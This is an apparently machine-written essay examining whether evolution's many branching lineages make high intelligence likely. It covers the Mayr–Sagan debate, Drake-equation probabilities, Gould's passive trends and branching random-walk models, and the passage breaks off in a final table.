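# The tree-of-life argument: do many branching lineages make high intelligence likely?

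## The argument and where it comes from

The tree-of-life argument is that evolution is likely to produce high intelligence because it produces so many lineages that develop in different directions, even though nothing steers any of them towards intelligence. Living things descend from common ancestors by repeated splitting, so the history of life has the shape of a tree, and on Earth that tree has grown an enormous number of branches. Nearly all of them led to creatures without much of a mind, such as bacteria, mosses and clams, while one led to human beings, which is roughly the pattern to expect if the argument is right.

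"Tree-of-life argument" is a description, not an established name, and no one author devised the reasoning. Its parts lie scattered through a long dispute, mostly between biologists and astronomers, about whether intelligence exists on other planets. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Life branches into very many lineages.
2. Those lineages adapt in different ways, since they live in different places, feed differently and inherit different bodies.
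3. Some of the adaptations raise cognition, because in some ways of life an animal that learns or plans better leaves more offspring.
4. So some lineage probably reaches high cognition, though most do not and none is aiming at it.

The premises are modest, but they do not logically guarantee the conclusion. Cognition might have stopped developing early in every lineage that gained it. Or each lineage's chance of reaching high intelligence might be so small that, even with billions of lineages, the chance that any of them would reach it is near zero. So the argument depends on how small each lineage's chance is and on whether those chances were independent.

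A lineage is a species or group together with its ancestors and descendants. A clade, such as the mammals, is an ancestor and all its descendants. Clades are nested, with primates inside mammals and mammals inside vertebrates, so it is hard to count how many lineages have "failed" to become intelligent.

### Ladder and tree

An older picture ranks living things on a ladder, the "great chain of being" or *scala naturae*, with simple organisms at the bottom and humans at the top. People who think of evolution as a climb up this ladder tend to expect intelligence wherever life has had enough time. Darwin's diagram of divergence in *On the Origin of Species*, reproduced in *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress*, instead shows lines that fork and spread, with no top rung.

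In the ladder picture, a bacterium is a creature that has not yet advanced, whereas in the tree picture it sits at the tip of its own branch, with an ancestry as long as ours, and is well adapted to its own way of life. Anyone who believes in the ladder has to explain why bacteria are still bacteria after almost four billion years. On the tree they are the ordinary case, and the question is how far the most extreme branch gets. Ladder thinking still exists, and *Fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligent life emerges* (2015) blames it for a persistent mistake among people who estimate the odds of intelligence elsewhere. They treat human intelligence as separate from the intelligence of other animals, when the two are continuous.

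Convergence is the separate evolution of a similar trait in different lineages. Whales and fish, for example, have similar shapes because both adapted to water, though their ancestries are quite different. If lineages converge on high cognition, a tree with many branches has many ways of reaching it. Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on particular earlier events that could have gone otherwise. If high cognition depends on a long run of such events, extra branches help much less. Vakoch (2013) recounts in *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis* that the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky used the whale and fish example himself, then pointed out that lineages in similar environments have in many cases diverged.

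### What would count as success

"High cognition" can mean two things, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. Complex cognition is the flexible learning, problem solving, planning and social skill seen in apes, crows, dolphins, elephants and octopuses. Technological intelligence is the ability to build technology that accumulates over generations. A branching tree might be very likely to produce complex cognition but very unlikely to produce technological intelligence.

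In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the University of Arizona biologist Dornhaus expects problem solving to be common wherever life exists, because so many different animals on Earth have evolved it and because biologists have a fair idea of when it is advantageous. Human-like intelligence has appeared once, for reasons nobody has established, and Dornhaus expects it to be rare. The palaeontologist C. Owen Lovejoy made a similar distinction in 1981. By Vakoch's account, Lovejoy thought that intelligence could be quite common beyond Earth, but that "cognition", a word Lovejoy reserved for human intelligence, resulted from our particular history and would be much rarer.

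The ambiguity also runs through the number that astronomers use for this question. In the early 1960s the astronomer Frank Drake wrote an equation for N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

N = N\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × f_L

The early factors are the number of stars, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of suitable planets in each system and the fraction of those on which life arises. The tree-of-life argument concerns the next factor, f_i, the fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence evolves. The two factors after that are f_c, the fraction of planets with intelligent beings on which a communicating technical civilisation develops, and f_L, the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which such a civilisation exists.

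The Drake equation does not define "intelligent". If chimpanzees and crows count, f_i can be high, but f_c must then account for the rarity of species that build radios, while if only humans count, f_i accounts for most of that rarity. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, found estimates in the literature from very high to very low, with the full range of estimates and models covering 100 orders of magnitude. Some of that spread presumably comes from different definitions of intelligence.

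### Simpson's humanoids

The classic biologists' case against intelligence elsewhere is George Gaylord Simpson's "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", published in *Science* in 1964. Simpson was a palaeontologist and a founder of the evolutionary synthesis, which joined natural selection to genetics in the 1930s and 1940s. According to *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (Conway Morris, 2003), he thought suitable planets scarce and life scarcer, but the universe so big that many planets must still have life. He multiplied four probabilities: that suitable planets exist, that life arises on them, that it evolves in a predictable way, and that such evolution ends in humanoids. He called the last almost negligible, and the product not significantly greater than zero.

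Simpson's reason was that evolution is contingent. In a passage that Vakoch quotes, he wrote that the fossil record has "no central line" along which single-celled creatures advanced towards humans as if towards a goal. Every living species, including ours, is the product of its whole history, and would have been different if that history had started differently or if any event along the way had been different.

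This is a strong argument that *Homo sapiens* will not evolve twice. It applies equally to the house sparrow, but that tells us nothing about whether other planets have flying animals. Simpson had defined a humanoid broadly, as a living organism with intelligence comparable to ours and not necessarily our anatomy. But his conclusion was about the chance of "duplicating man". Almost half a century later, Cirkovic (2014) went back over the argument in *Evolutionary contingency and SETI revisited* and criticized this shift in meaning, among other things.

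Not all the founders of the synthesis agreed with Simpson. H. J. Muller, the geneticist who had shown that X-rays cause mutations, thought intelligence was a natural product of evolution, even though he accepted that chance determines which mutations take hold and that alien bodies might take a wide range of forms.

### Mayr against Sagan

In 1995 the dispute culminated in a debate between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan in *The Bioastronomy News*, a Planetary Society newsletter. The Society reprinted it in full in its magazine the following year as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*. Mayr, a Harvard evolutionary biologist, was another founder of the synthesis. Sagan was an astronomer at Cornell and a leading advocate of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which mostly means listening for radio signals. Both agreed that planets were plentiful and that life probably arose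 on many of them. Mayr wrote that the pathways of evolution resemble a tree "with all of its branches and twigs", and Sagan wrote that evolution does not plan to develop intelligent life a few billion years ahead. They therefore agreed about the shape of evolution but disagreed about what the tree implies.

Mayr, in *Can SETI Succeed?*, went up the tree from the root and counted the branches that came to nothing.

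| Part of the tree | Branches in Mayr's count | Branches that led to high intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and their relatives | 50 to 100 lineages in 2 billion years | None |
| Fungi and plants | Millions of species | None |
| Animals | About 60 to 80 phyla (the major animal groups) | One, the chordates |
| Chordates | "Numerous lineages" | One, the vertebrates |
| Vertebrates | Fishes, amphibians, reptiles, birds, mammals | One, the mammals |
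| Mammals | About 24 orders | One, the primates |
| All species that ever lived | Perhaps 50 billion | One |

Mayr estimated the 50 billion species from 30 million living species and an average species lifetime of about 100,000 years, and he admitted that the figure was speculative. He thought the millions of lineages that never evolved high intelligence were the best evidence that it is improbable.

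Some entries in Mayr's count are weaker than others. Complex cells arose from simpler ones, so at least one early microbial line does have intelligent descendants. Sagan argued in *The SETI Debate* that bacteria-like cells "are our ancestors" and in that sense have evolved smartness. Mayr could fairly answer that the bacteria alive today are our cousins and have had as long to evolve as we have. Mayr also gives the number of animal phyla as 60 or more in his opening statement but "28-plus" in his reply. And mammals stand alone among vertebrates only if the standard for intelligence excludes ravens and parrots, to which Mayr himself allowed "rudiments of intelligence". His count therefore covers only technological intelligence and is little evidence of how often complex cognition evolves.

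Mayr could think of only two possible reasons why high intelligence is so rare. One was that natural selection does not favour it at all, since millions of species get along fine without it. The other was that it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Brains need a great deal of energy, and the human brain also seems to have needed an unusual series of circumstances. Mayr cited a suggestion that our ancestors had to leave the trees completely before mothers had their arms free to carry infants who were helpless while their brains finished growing. By his dates, the large modern brain has existed for less than 6 percent of the time since our lineage split from that of the chimpanzees.

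These two reasons affect the argument differently. If selection never favoured high intelligence, the third premise of the tree-of-life argument would hold only for modest improvements, and more branches would not help much. But the survival of species without a trait is poor evidence that selection never favours it. Most species survive without wings, yet wings are useful to birds. If high intelligence is merely very hard to acquire, all the premises still hold, and the argument's strength depends on how hard it is. Mayr's best evidence of difficulty was a comparison with eyes, which he estimated had evolved at least 40 times in unrelated lineages. But he compared eyes of any sort with only the narrowest kind of intelligence.

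Sagan began his defence by defining the object of SETI's search as "the functional equivalent of humans". He meant any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes, whether or not they resembled humans and whether they lived on land, in the sea or in the air. Simpson had in effect multiplied the chances along a single route, and a long product of small numbers is always tiny. Sagan proposed adding the chances of different routes. "There may be many different evolutionary pathways, each unlikely", he wrote, but their sum might be quite substantial. If the routes have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance that some route succeeds is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, which can be large even when no single term is.

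Sagan's point about multiple pathways answers Simpson, but it does not by itself make intelligence likely, because Sagan did not estimate how many pathways there are. The tree-of-life argument needs many pathways and also enough diverse lineages to evolve along a fair number of them, since a pathway is only a possible history and a lineage is an actual one. Even a billion lineages would be little help if the only pathway to radio astronomy were extremely improbable.

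Sagan also claimed more than the tree-of-life argument needs. He wrote that, if nothing else differs, it is "better to be smart than to be stupid", and he saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr replied that if smartness were simply better, bacteria, fungi and plants should have evolved it. This is a fair objection to a general push towards intelligence, but the tree-of-life argument requires only that smartness is an advantage in some ways of life. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the extremes of a branching tree can rise without any general push. Sagan also imagined a curve for the arrival of technology on living planets, which stood at something like 50 percent after 5 billion years and perhaps neared 100 percent after 10 billion. Mayr objected to the curve and called the thinking behind it deterministic. Sagan had based it on the timing of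 Earth alone.

Sagan's strongest objection was that Mayr "cannot have it both ways" about using Earth as evidence. Mayr relied on life on Earth when he counted the species that never developed high intelligence. If Earth is a fair guide, Sagan answered, then Earth-like planets have enormous numbers of species, and at least one of them develops technology well within the lifetime of its star. If nobody should extrapolate from a single example, then no estimate based on Earth is justified, including Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion.

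Mayr can consistently treat Earth as a single trial when the question is how often planets produce technology, and as many trials when the question is how often lineages do. But to get a rate per planet, he has to multiply the rate per lineage by the number of lineages, and one in 50 billion times 50 billion species is about one. In his last reply Mayr changed his argument, writing that he was not talking about the possibility of extraterrestrial intelligence but about the probability of establishing it with the available means. Sagan took this as a concession.

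Neither man said what should count as a separate chance. Dornhaus considers the alternatives. If the unit is the planet, perhaps because the first intelligent species prevents others from becoming intelligent, then human-like intelligence evolved in one case out of one, which is hardly informative. If every living species had its own chance, the rate is about one in 10 million. Neither unit is quite right, since two sister species of beetle, for example, did not have independent chances of evolving human-like intelligence. The count should include only lineages, living or extinct, that were distinct enough to have had their own chance, and nobody knows how many there are.

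## How many small chances add up

Neither Mayr nor Sagan worked out what a very small chance amounts to when billions of species each have one. The calculation is short. Suppose that each of N lineages has the same probability p of reaching high intelligence, and that what happens in one lineage makes no difference to the others. (N here is a number of lineages, whereas in Drake's equation it is a number of civilisations.) Each lineage fails with probability 1 − p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. In every other case at least one lineage succeeds, so:

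P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, 1 − p is almost the same as e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, and the formula simplifies to:

P(at least one success) ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

If each of N lineages has a chance p of success, the expected number of successes is Np, the average over many planets with the same N and p. Only this product matters, so a billion lineages with one chance in a billion each average as many successes as a thousand lineages with one chance in a thousand each.

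| Expected number of successes (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Mayr's figures fall in the middle of this table. With p at one in 50 billion and N at 50 billion, Np is 1 and the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. About 37 percent of such planets would never have an intelligent species, 37 percent would have exactly one, and 26 percent would have two or more. The "utter improbability" that Mayr saw in high intelligence therefore applies to any single lineage, even though the biosphere as a whole is likely to produce at least one intelligent species.

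### The trouble with one in 50 billion

The 63 percent is not evidence that living planets usually produce intelligence, because any species count gives the same answer. The value of p came from dividing one success by the number of species on Earth, N, and 1/N multiplied by N is always 1. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) estimates that about 1 billion species have ever lived, on the grounds that some 11 million are alive today and more than 99 percent of all species are extinct. That is a fiftieth of Mayr's total, but it makes p one in a billion, so the chance per planet is still 63 percent.

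Suppose that the true p is one in 50 trillion, a thousand times smaller than Mayr's figure. Only about one planet in a thousand would then produce an intelligent species. Biologists on such a planet would count one success among 50 billion species and estimate the chance of an intelligent species arising there at 63 percent. That would be more than 600 times too high, and no count of their own planet's species could reveal the mistake. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) makes the same point about planets. Our being the only such species on Earth fits about equally well with a per-planet probability of 0.01, 10^−10 or 10^−100.

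Even without this bias, one success would be weak evidence. If someone had picked Earth at random from all planets with life and found one intelligent species on it, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for Np would run from about 0.03 to 5.6. The chance that such a planet produces at least one intelligent species could then be anywhere from under 3 percent to over 99 percent.

### Related species

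The formula also requires the species' chances to be independent, and they are not. Rahvar and Rouhani point out that Neanderthals and Denisovans were intelligent too. If they count, Earth has had at least three successes. But all three species inherited their large brains from recent common ancestors, so they are much closer to one success than to three.

Lacki calls an independent opportunity for intelligence to evolve a "birthsite", which could be anything from a whole planet to a single speciation. Between these, one might count major body plans. Mayr's figure of 60 to 80 animal phyla gives about 70 trials, so for an even chance of at least one success, each phylum needs a probability of about 1 percent. With Mayr's other figure of 28 phyla, each needs 2.4 percent. These probabilities are far larger than one in 50 billion, and someone would have to justify them. Phyla are also not a natural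 unit, since the chordates include both sea squirts and apes, and it would be odd to count those as a single trial.

A cleaner approach is to define an effective number of independent trials, the number of unrelated lineages that would have the same chance of at least one success as the real, related ones. For example, suppose 100,000 lineages fall into 100 groups of 1,000, and intelligence requires two steps with probabilities of 1 percent and one in 1,000. Each lineage has its own chance at the less likely step, but the 1 percent step might occur at any depth in the tree.

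| Where the 1% step happens | Expected number of intelligent lineages | Chance of at least one | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately in every lineage | 1 | 63% | 100,000 |
| Once in the ancestor of each group | 1 | 47% | about 63,000 |
| Once, in the ancestor of all the lineages | 1 | 1% | about 1,000 |

The expected number of intelligent lineages is 1 in every row, but their distribution across planets differs. If the 1 percent step happens once at the root, 99 planets in 100 have no intelligent lineages and the other has about 100. So shared ancestry can greatly reduce the chance that a particular planet has any intelligent lineages without changing the average.

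If the first intelligent species keeps any others from evolving, as Dornhaus supposes it might, the lineages are not independent. This kind of dependence doesn't change the chance of at least one success, because it begins only after the first success.

### What every branch depends on

The bottom row of the table is an example of a shared precondition, a trait or event on which all the lineages depend. Call its probability q. If the precondition fails, every branch fails with it, and if it holds, the branches have their usual chances. So:

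P(at least one success) = q × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The part in brackets can never exceed 1, so the total can never exceed q, however many branches follow. If q is 1 percent, Mayr's 63 percent falls to 0.63 percent. Raising the number of species from 50 billion to 50 trillion brings the total up to 1 percent, and adding more species after that makes no difference.

If intelligence has several shared preconditions and they are independent, their probabilities multiply. Lacki gives a simple case in which each condition holds half the time. The chance that all of them hold is one in 1,024 with ten conditions and about 10^−30 with 100. Someone who thinks only a few conditions matter can reasonably expect intelligence on most planets with life, while someone who thinks hundreds matter will expect it almost nowhere. Lacki attributes much of the disagreement over intelligence beyond Earth to this difference.

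The tree-of-life argument can allow for many conditions if they apply separately to each branch, because one branch's failure doesn't affect the others. But having many branches doesn't make a condition near the root more likely to be met. Biologists disagree about which steps in Earth's history belong near the root, and the formula can't be used to decide.

### Adding up pathways

Sagan replied to Simpson that many unlikely pathways may have a substantial sum, which is the same arithmetic applied to pathways instead of lineages. The sum of the chances is the expected number of successes. It is never smaller than the probability of at least one success, and the two are very close when successes are rare. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) calculates both for signals from planets within a given distance. For 100 light years, the probability that a signal has reached us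 from at least one planet is 0.0021, and the sum is 0.0022. For 500 light years, they are 0.229 and 0.273.

So a small sum is reliable, but a large one can be misleading, and the sum need not be large even when there are many pathways. Longer pathways are more numerous because each step has several continuations, but each is less likely to succeed because more steps can fail. If every step has n continuations and each succeeds with a fixed probability s, there are n^h pathways of h steps, each with probability s^h, so the sum is (ns)^h. It grows with length if ns is greater than 1 and shrinks if ns is less than 1. With ten continuations per step, the sum grows if steps succeed one time in five and shrinks if they succeed one time in twenty.

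Steps may also get harder as a lineage goes on. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (Krug, 2019) reviews models of how populations evolve through a large space of possible genes, where a route is open only if every step raises fitness. *Accessibility percolation on n-trees* (2013) applies this rule to a tree in which each point has a random fitness and branches into n others. A route of h steps has h + 1 points, and it is open only if their fitnesses are in ascending order. Just one of the (h + 1)! possible orders is ascending, and there are n^h routes, so the expected number of open routes is n^h/(h + 1)!.

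With ten continuations at every step, there are on average about 250 open routes of ten steps, two of twenty steps and 0.0001 of thirty steps. For any fixed n, the routes eventually close because their number grows by the same factor at each step, while the chance that each is open falls by an ever larger factor. Krug reports that long routes stay open only if n increases with the route's length, h, to more than about h/e, or 0.37h.

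Experiments on real genes also show that a great number of possible routes may include few usable ones. Daniel Weinreich and colleagues, whose work Krug describes, built all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance. Together, the five mutations raise resistance to one antibiotic about 100,000-fold. They can occur in 120 orders, but resistance increases at every step in only 18 of these. A later analysis also allowed mutations to reverse. This raised the number of possible routes from 120 to more than 18 billion, but the number in which every step increases resistance rose only from 18 to 27.

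Another of Krug's results shows that a sum close to 1 can be misleading. In a model where a set of mutations can occur in any order, the expected number of open routes to the fittest combination is exactly 1, however many mutations there are. Yet most of the simulated cases had no open route, while a few had a great many. In those few, the starting point happened to have very low fitness, which left plenty of room to climb. All the routes share that starting point, so it is a shared precondition like those above.

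None of this shows that Sagan was wrong. Krug's models assign fitness at random, which probably makes evolutionary routes harder to follow than they are in nature, and Krug notes that routes are easier to follow if fitness tends to rise along the way. Findings about antibiotic resistance genes also may not apply to the evolution of brains. But Sagan's sum is substantial only if the number of pathways to intelligence grows faster than the probability of each one shrinks, and nobody has measured either rate.

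### When p is unknown

The examples so far have used a definite value of p, but nobody knows p to within many orders of magnitude. This uncertainty changes the answer more than any of the other corrections. Suppose p lies between 10^−20 and 1, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. With 50 billion species, Np exceeds 1 whenever p is above 2 × 10^−11, which has a probability of about 53 percent.

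Few of the possible values of p give a planet middling odds, even though the overall chance is close to even. In about 51 percent of the range, the chance of at least one intelligent species is over 95 percent, and in 40 percent of it the chance is under 5 percent. Only the remaining 9 percent lies in between, because the chance rises from 5 to 95 percent as Np increases by a factor of about 60, which is less than 2 of the 20 orders of magnitude in the range. So intelligence is probably either almost inevitable on planets like ours or almost impossible, and we do not know which.

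The physicist Edwin Jaynes made a similar argument in 1968 about dissolving an unknown compound in a long row of beakers of water. Before any test, one should expect it to dissolve in nearly all the beakers or almost none, since it would be a strange coincidence if the small differences between beakers were just enough to change the result in half of them. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), Kipping and Lewis derive the same two-peaked pattern for the fraction F of places that a technological species occupies. They spread their uncertainty evenly over the orders of magnitude of the ratio between the rates at which such species appear and vanish, which makes the probability density of F proportional to 1/[F(1 − F)], highest near 0 and 1. Jaynes thought that testing one beaker would nearly settle the matter, but Kipping and Lewis reply that our own planet cannot be the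 test beaker, because we would not be here to see a failure.

When p is this uncertain, extra branches raise the chance of intelligence much less than they seem to. If p were known to be one in 50 billion, ten times as many species would raise the chance from 63 percent to 99.995 percent. If p could be anywhere in the 20 orders of magnitude, ten times as many species would add only five percentage points to the share of the range in which Np exceeds 1. Lacki's results are an extreme example. With one trial for each of the roughly 10^21 rocky planets in the observable universe, Lacki's best estimate is an 18 percent chance that intelligence exists elsewhere in it. With the largest number of trials that physics allows, about 10^119, the estimate rises to 25 percent.

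The result also depends on the lowest value of p considered. If the range runs down to 10^−100, Np exceeds 1 in only about 11 percent of it. Kipping and Lewis see no sensible lower limit at present, whereas Lacki tries to derive one from the number of possible genomes. The 53 percent therefore reflects the choice of range more than it reflects evolution, as does any figure obtained this way.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed how misleading it is to ignore this uncertainty. The paradox is that our galaxy should apparently contain many civilisations, yet we see none. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the probability of a civilisation at each star. If every factor is 0.1, the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10^−44. But suppose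 we know only that each factor lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Each factor still averages 0.1, but the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because several factors may be small at once. As with shared ancestry, the chance of at least one success falls even though the expected number stays the same.

Sandberg and colleagues made the calculation more realistic by giving every factor in Drake's equation a range. They found a 52 percent chance that the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is below one, even though the average over all their cases was 27 million. Most of the spread comes from f_l, the origin of life, which they calculate with the at-least-one formula, replacing Np with the product of the rate of suitable chemical events, the volume and the time available. For f_i, the factor that matters to the tree-of-life argument, they used only the range of published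 guesses, from 0.001 to 1. This was a cautious choice, since more uncertainty would have strengthened their case. With Mayr's species count, though, a minimum of 0.001 means that p is at least one in 50 trillion, and no one has evidence for that.

### Two models from 2026

Two recent models of civilisations in our galaxy show how much the results can depend on f_i. Rahvar and Rouhani combine f_i with the factors for life and technology into a single probability f, and set it to 1 in their main case because, they argue, evolution tends to increase complexity, which makes intelligence certain and "just a matter of time". They assume about a million Earth-like planets in the galaxy, with 5 billion years of life on each and one intelligent species per planet. On these figures, the galaxy would have no more than one civilisation at a time only if civilisations lasted about 5,000 years or less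 on average.

Rahvar and Rouhani describe this as an upper bound on how long civilisations last, under optimistic assumptions, and they acknowledge that a smaller f would allow longer lives. The bound is 5,000 years divided by f, the fraction of planets that produce a civilisation. If one planet in 100 does, the bound is 500,000 years, and if one in a million does, it is the whole 5 billion years and rules nothing out. If f is 1, it makes no difference whether Earth had a billion species or ten, or whether they were related. The tree-of-life argument relies on many branches to make intelligence likely, whereas Rahvar and Rouhani rely on a general push towards complexity, and the evidence for such a push is contested.

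Spahn and Teufl don't assume that life is certain to advance. In their model, a planet is always in one of four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life or "Space Age", when its inhabitants can send and receive signals between stars. It stays in each stage for a random time and then moves on or falls back. When a planet leaves the primitive stage, it loses all its life with probability α. Intelligent life falls back to primitive life with probability β, and a Space Age collapses all the way to primitive life with probability γ. In their main example, all three probabilities are 0.1, and the average stay is 500 million years without life and 4 billion years with primitive life, both taken from Earth.

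By these figures, about 59 percent of planets around Sun-like stars would have reached the intelligent stage at least once by Earth's present age of 4.5 billion years. This is close to Mayr's 63 percent because Spahn and Teufl set the average waiting time equal to the time intelligence took to appear on Earth, the only planet known to have it. An event that occurs at random at a constant rate has about a 63 percent chance of happening within its average waiting time.

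They also ran the model 100,000 times with random parameters and found that the chance of our having received a signal was mostly either very low or very high. The median was below 7 percent if a tenth of stars have a habitable planet, and below 42 percent if six tenths do. But they let the average time life spends in the primitive stage vary only from 1 million to 10 billion years. Even at 10 billion years, with few extinctions, about a third of the planets that gained life early would have intelligent life by Earth's age. The random runs therefore include many worlds where setbacks delay intelligence, but hardly any where intelligence is so improbable that it would take a trillion years to evolve.

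Without branches, the model also can't track how far a planet's lineages have already evolved. When an intelligent species dies out, the planet returns to the primitive stage, where the average wait is another 4 billion years. If humans went extinct on Earth, apes, crows, dolphins and elephants would remain, each with its own chance of evolving further. The next wait might be much shorter than the first, or it might never end if none of them could get any further. Distinguishing these cases would require a model with separate lineages that have different starting points.

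## Why the largest value in a branching tree rises without a general trend

In a model with separate lineages, the trait being modeled can increase or decrease independently in each one. As the tree grows, its most extreme lineage tends to become more extreme, even if every lineage is as likely to decrease as to increase. The chance p that a single lineage reaches high intelligence then depends on how fast lineages diverge, how long they have been evolving and what constrains them.

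### Gould's left wall

Gould based an account of the whole history of life on this effect in *Full House* (1996), published in Britain as *Life's Grandeur*. He thought that people misread trends because they watch an average or a record-holder instead of the whole range of cases. In baseball, one of the book's two main examples, seven players reached a batting average of 0.400, or four hits in every ten attempts, between 1900 and 1930, and nobody has done so since 1941. Gould argued that batters had not become worse. As play improved, the gap between the best players and the ordinary ones narrowed, and this smaller spread brought the best averages down.

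The book's example of a rising maximum is the complexity of life. Gould made the same argument in a 1994 article, *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*. He held that chemistry and physics made life begin next to a "left wall", the lower limit of complexity for anything that could live and leave fossils. Lineages that became simpler moved into the range bacteria already filled, while those that became more complex extended it. Over 3.5 billion years a few lineages drifted far from the wall, which raised the maximum, but bacteria remained the most common kind of creature. They still live in more environments than any other group, and each person's gut holds more *Escherichia coli* cells than there have ever been humans.

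The familiar sequence of jellyfish, trilobite, fish, dinosaur, mammal and human takes each record-holder from a different branch, so it is not a line of descent. Gould called it a "motley sequence of distantly related taxa". He also pointed out that simplicity can be as advantageous as complexity in many ways of life, as it is for parasites that have lost most of their ancestors' organs. His argument from timing is weaker. Life stayed almost entirely single-celled for the first five-sixths of its recorded history, which would be odd if complexity were generally an advantage. But Gould conceded that a lack of oxygen could explain the delay, and that lack would have held back a driven trend as much as a passive one.

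Natural selection may cause every step of a random walk, as when cave fish lose their eyes and hawks acquire sharper ones. The walk is random if the steps, taken over many lineages, show no bias towards increase or decrease. Critics objected to the idea that the rise in complexity was random. *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* takes Gould to mean that organisms wander into complexity without natural selection producing it. Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002) reports that by 1996 Gould accepted that both the most complex species and the average one may have grown more complex, but denied that this was progress.

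*Beware of Stephen J. Gould* also accuses Gould of misrepresenting other biologists as naive believers in progress. If he did, his argument was less original than he made it look, but it is no weaker.

### Passive and driven trends

In 1994, the biologist Daniel McShea distinguished two kinds of evolutionary trend and set out ways to test which kind a real trend is. In a passive trend, the kind Gould described, the average or maximum rises because lineages spread away from a lower limit, without a general bias towards increase. In a driven trend, most lineages are biased towards increase. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, describes the difference in terms of the forces acting on lineages, which point in different directions in a passive trend and mostly in the same direction in a driven one.

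| What to examine | Passive trend | Driven trend |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest value in the whole group | Stays near the lower limit | Rises along with the largest |
| Descendants of an ancestor well above the limit | Decreases about as common as increases | Mostly increases |
| Values within a subgroup well above the limit | Roughly symmetrical | A long upper tail, as in the whole group |

The smallest value can mislead because, if the upward bias is weak, some lineages will stay near the lower limit for a very long time and the trend will look passive. Comparing ancestors with descendants works only if the descendants could have become either simpler or more complex. A bacterium's descendants will mostly be more complex than it was, with or without an upward bias, so *Evolutionary Trends* recommends starting from an ancestor of intermediate complexity.

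The subgroup test relies on the same idea. A floor on body size can by itself give mammals as a whole a long upper tail of sizes. But a family of large mammals has sizes far above the floor, so if they trail off upwards too, the floor cannot be the reason. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, divides a single trend into passive and driven portions, and applies the method to the body size of rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals.

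Gould could cite only two early studies that looked for a tendency towards complexity within particular groups. McShea studied mammal vertebrae, and George Boyajian studied the wavy seams in the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid. Neither found one, though Gould admitted that two cases were too few to generalize from.

A trend can also be passive at one scale and driven at another. *Evolutionary Trends* describes a group in which some branches are driven steadily upwards and others steadily downwards. When there is a lower limit, the group as a whole shows a passive rise. So a sustained enlargement of the brain among our own ancestors would not show that animals in general are driven towards larger brains.

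### How far the furthest lineage gets

The mathematics is easiest with the logarithm of a trait such as body mass, because a doubling then counts the same for a shrew as for an elephant. Suppose this logarithm changes at random in each lineage, with an average change of zero and a variance of σ² per million years. The variances of independent changes add up, so after t million years the variance is σ²t. The standard deviation, which measures how far a lineage typically gets from its starting point, is σ√t, so a single lineage typically needs four times as long to get twice as far.

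Now take N independent lineages that all start from the same value. Their values form a bell curve, and the share of them more than z standard deviations above the start falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). The largest value should lie about where the expected number of lineages further out drops to one, so that N × e^(−z²/2) = 1. This gives z = √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives:

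maximum ≈ σ√(2t ln N)

The number of lineages, N, has only a weak effect on the largest value. Going from 5,000 lineages to 5 million raises √(2 ln N) from 4.1 to 5.6, so a thousandfold increase puts the largest value about a third farther from the starting value on the logarithmic scale.

In a growing tree, though, N increases with time. If each lineage splits at rate λ, there are about e^(λt) lineages after time t, so ln N is λt and the formula becomes:

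maximum ≈ σt√(2λ)

The largest value rises in proportion to time, even though no lineage is biased up or down and each one's typical distance from its starting value grows only as √t. This rise comes entirely from the growing number of lineages.

Most traits do not drift so freely, because large values have costs. For brains the main cost is energy. Biologists often represent costs as a pull back towards an optimum, which gets stronger the further a lineage strays. If the strength of the pull is α, a lineage that has strayed loses half its distance from the optimum, on average, in a time of (ln 2)/α, the half-life. Random change and the pull eventually balance, and the variance settles at σ²/(2α) however long the process continues. The largest of N values is again about √(2 ln N) standard deviations out, so:

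maximum ≈ σ√(ln N / α)

*A simple backward construction of Branching Brownian motion with large displacement* (2018) gives the same leading term for a branching tree with this kind of pull. In such a tree, more time raises the largest value only if it adds lineages.

A hypothetical example shows how much the pull matters. Let N be 5,000, t be 100 million years and σ be 0.05, so that a lineage typically changes by about 5 percent in a million years. With free drift, the maximum on the logarithmic scale is 0.05 × √(2 × 100 × 8.52), or 2.06. Since e^2.06 is about 8, the largest value is about 8 times the starting value. A pull with a half-life of 10 million years makes α 0.069. The maximum is then 0.05 × √(8.52 / 0.069), or 0.55, which is about 1.7 times the starting value. If N stayed the same, another 100 million years would raise the free-drift maximum to 2.92, or about 19 times the starting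 value, but would leave the maximum with the pull almost unchanged.

| Assumption | Multiple of the starting value after 100 million years | After 200 million years |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage, one standard deviation above the start | 1.6 | 2.0 |
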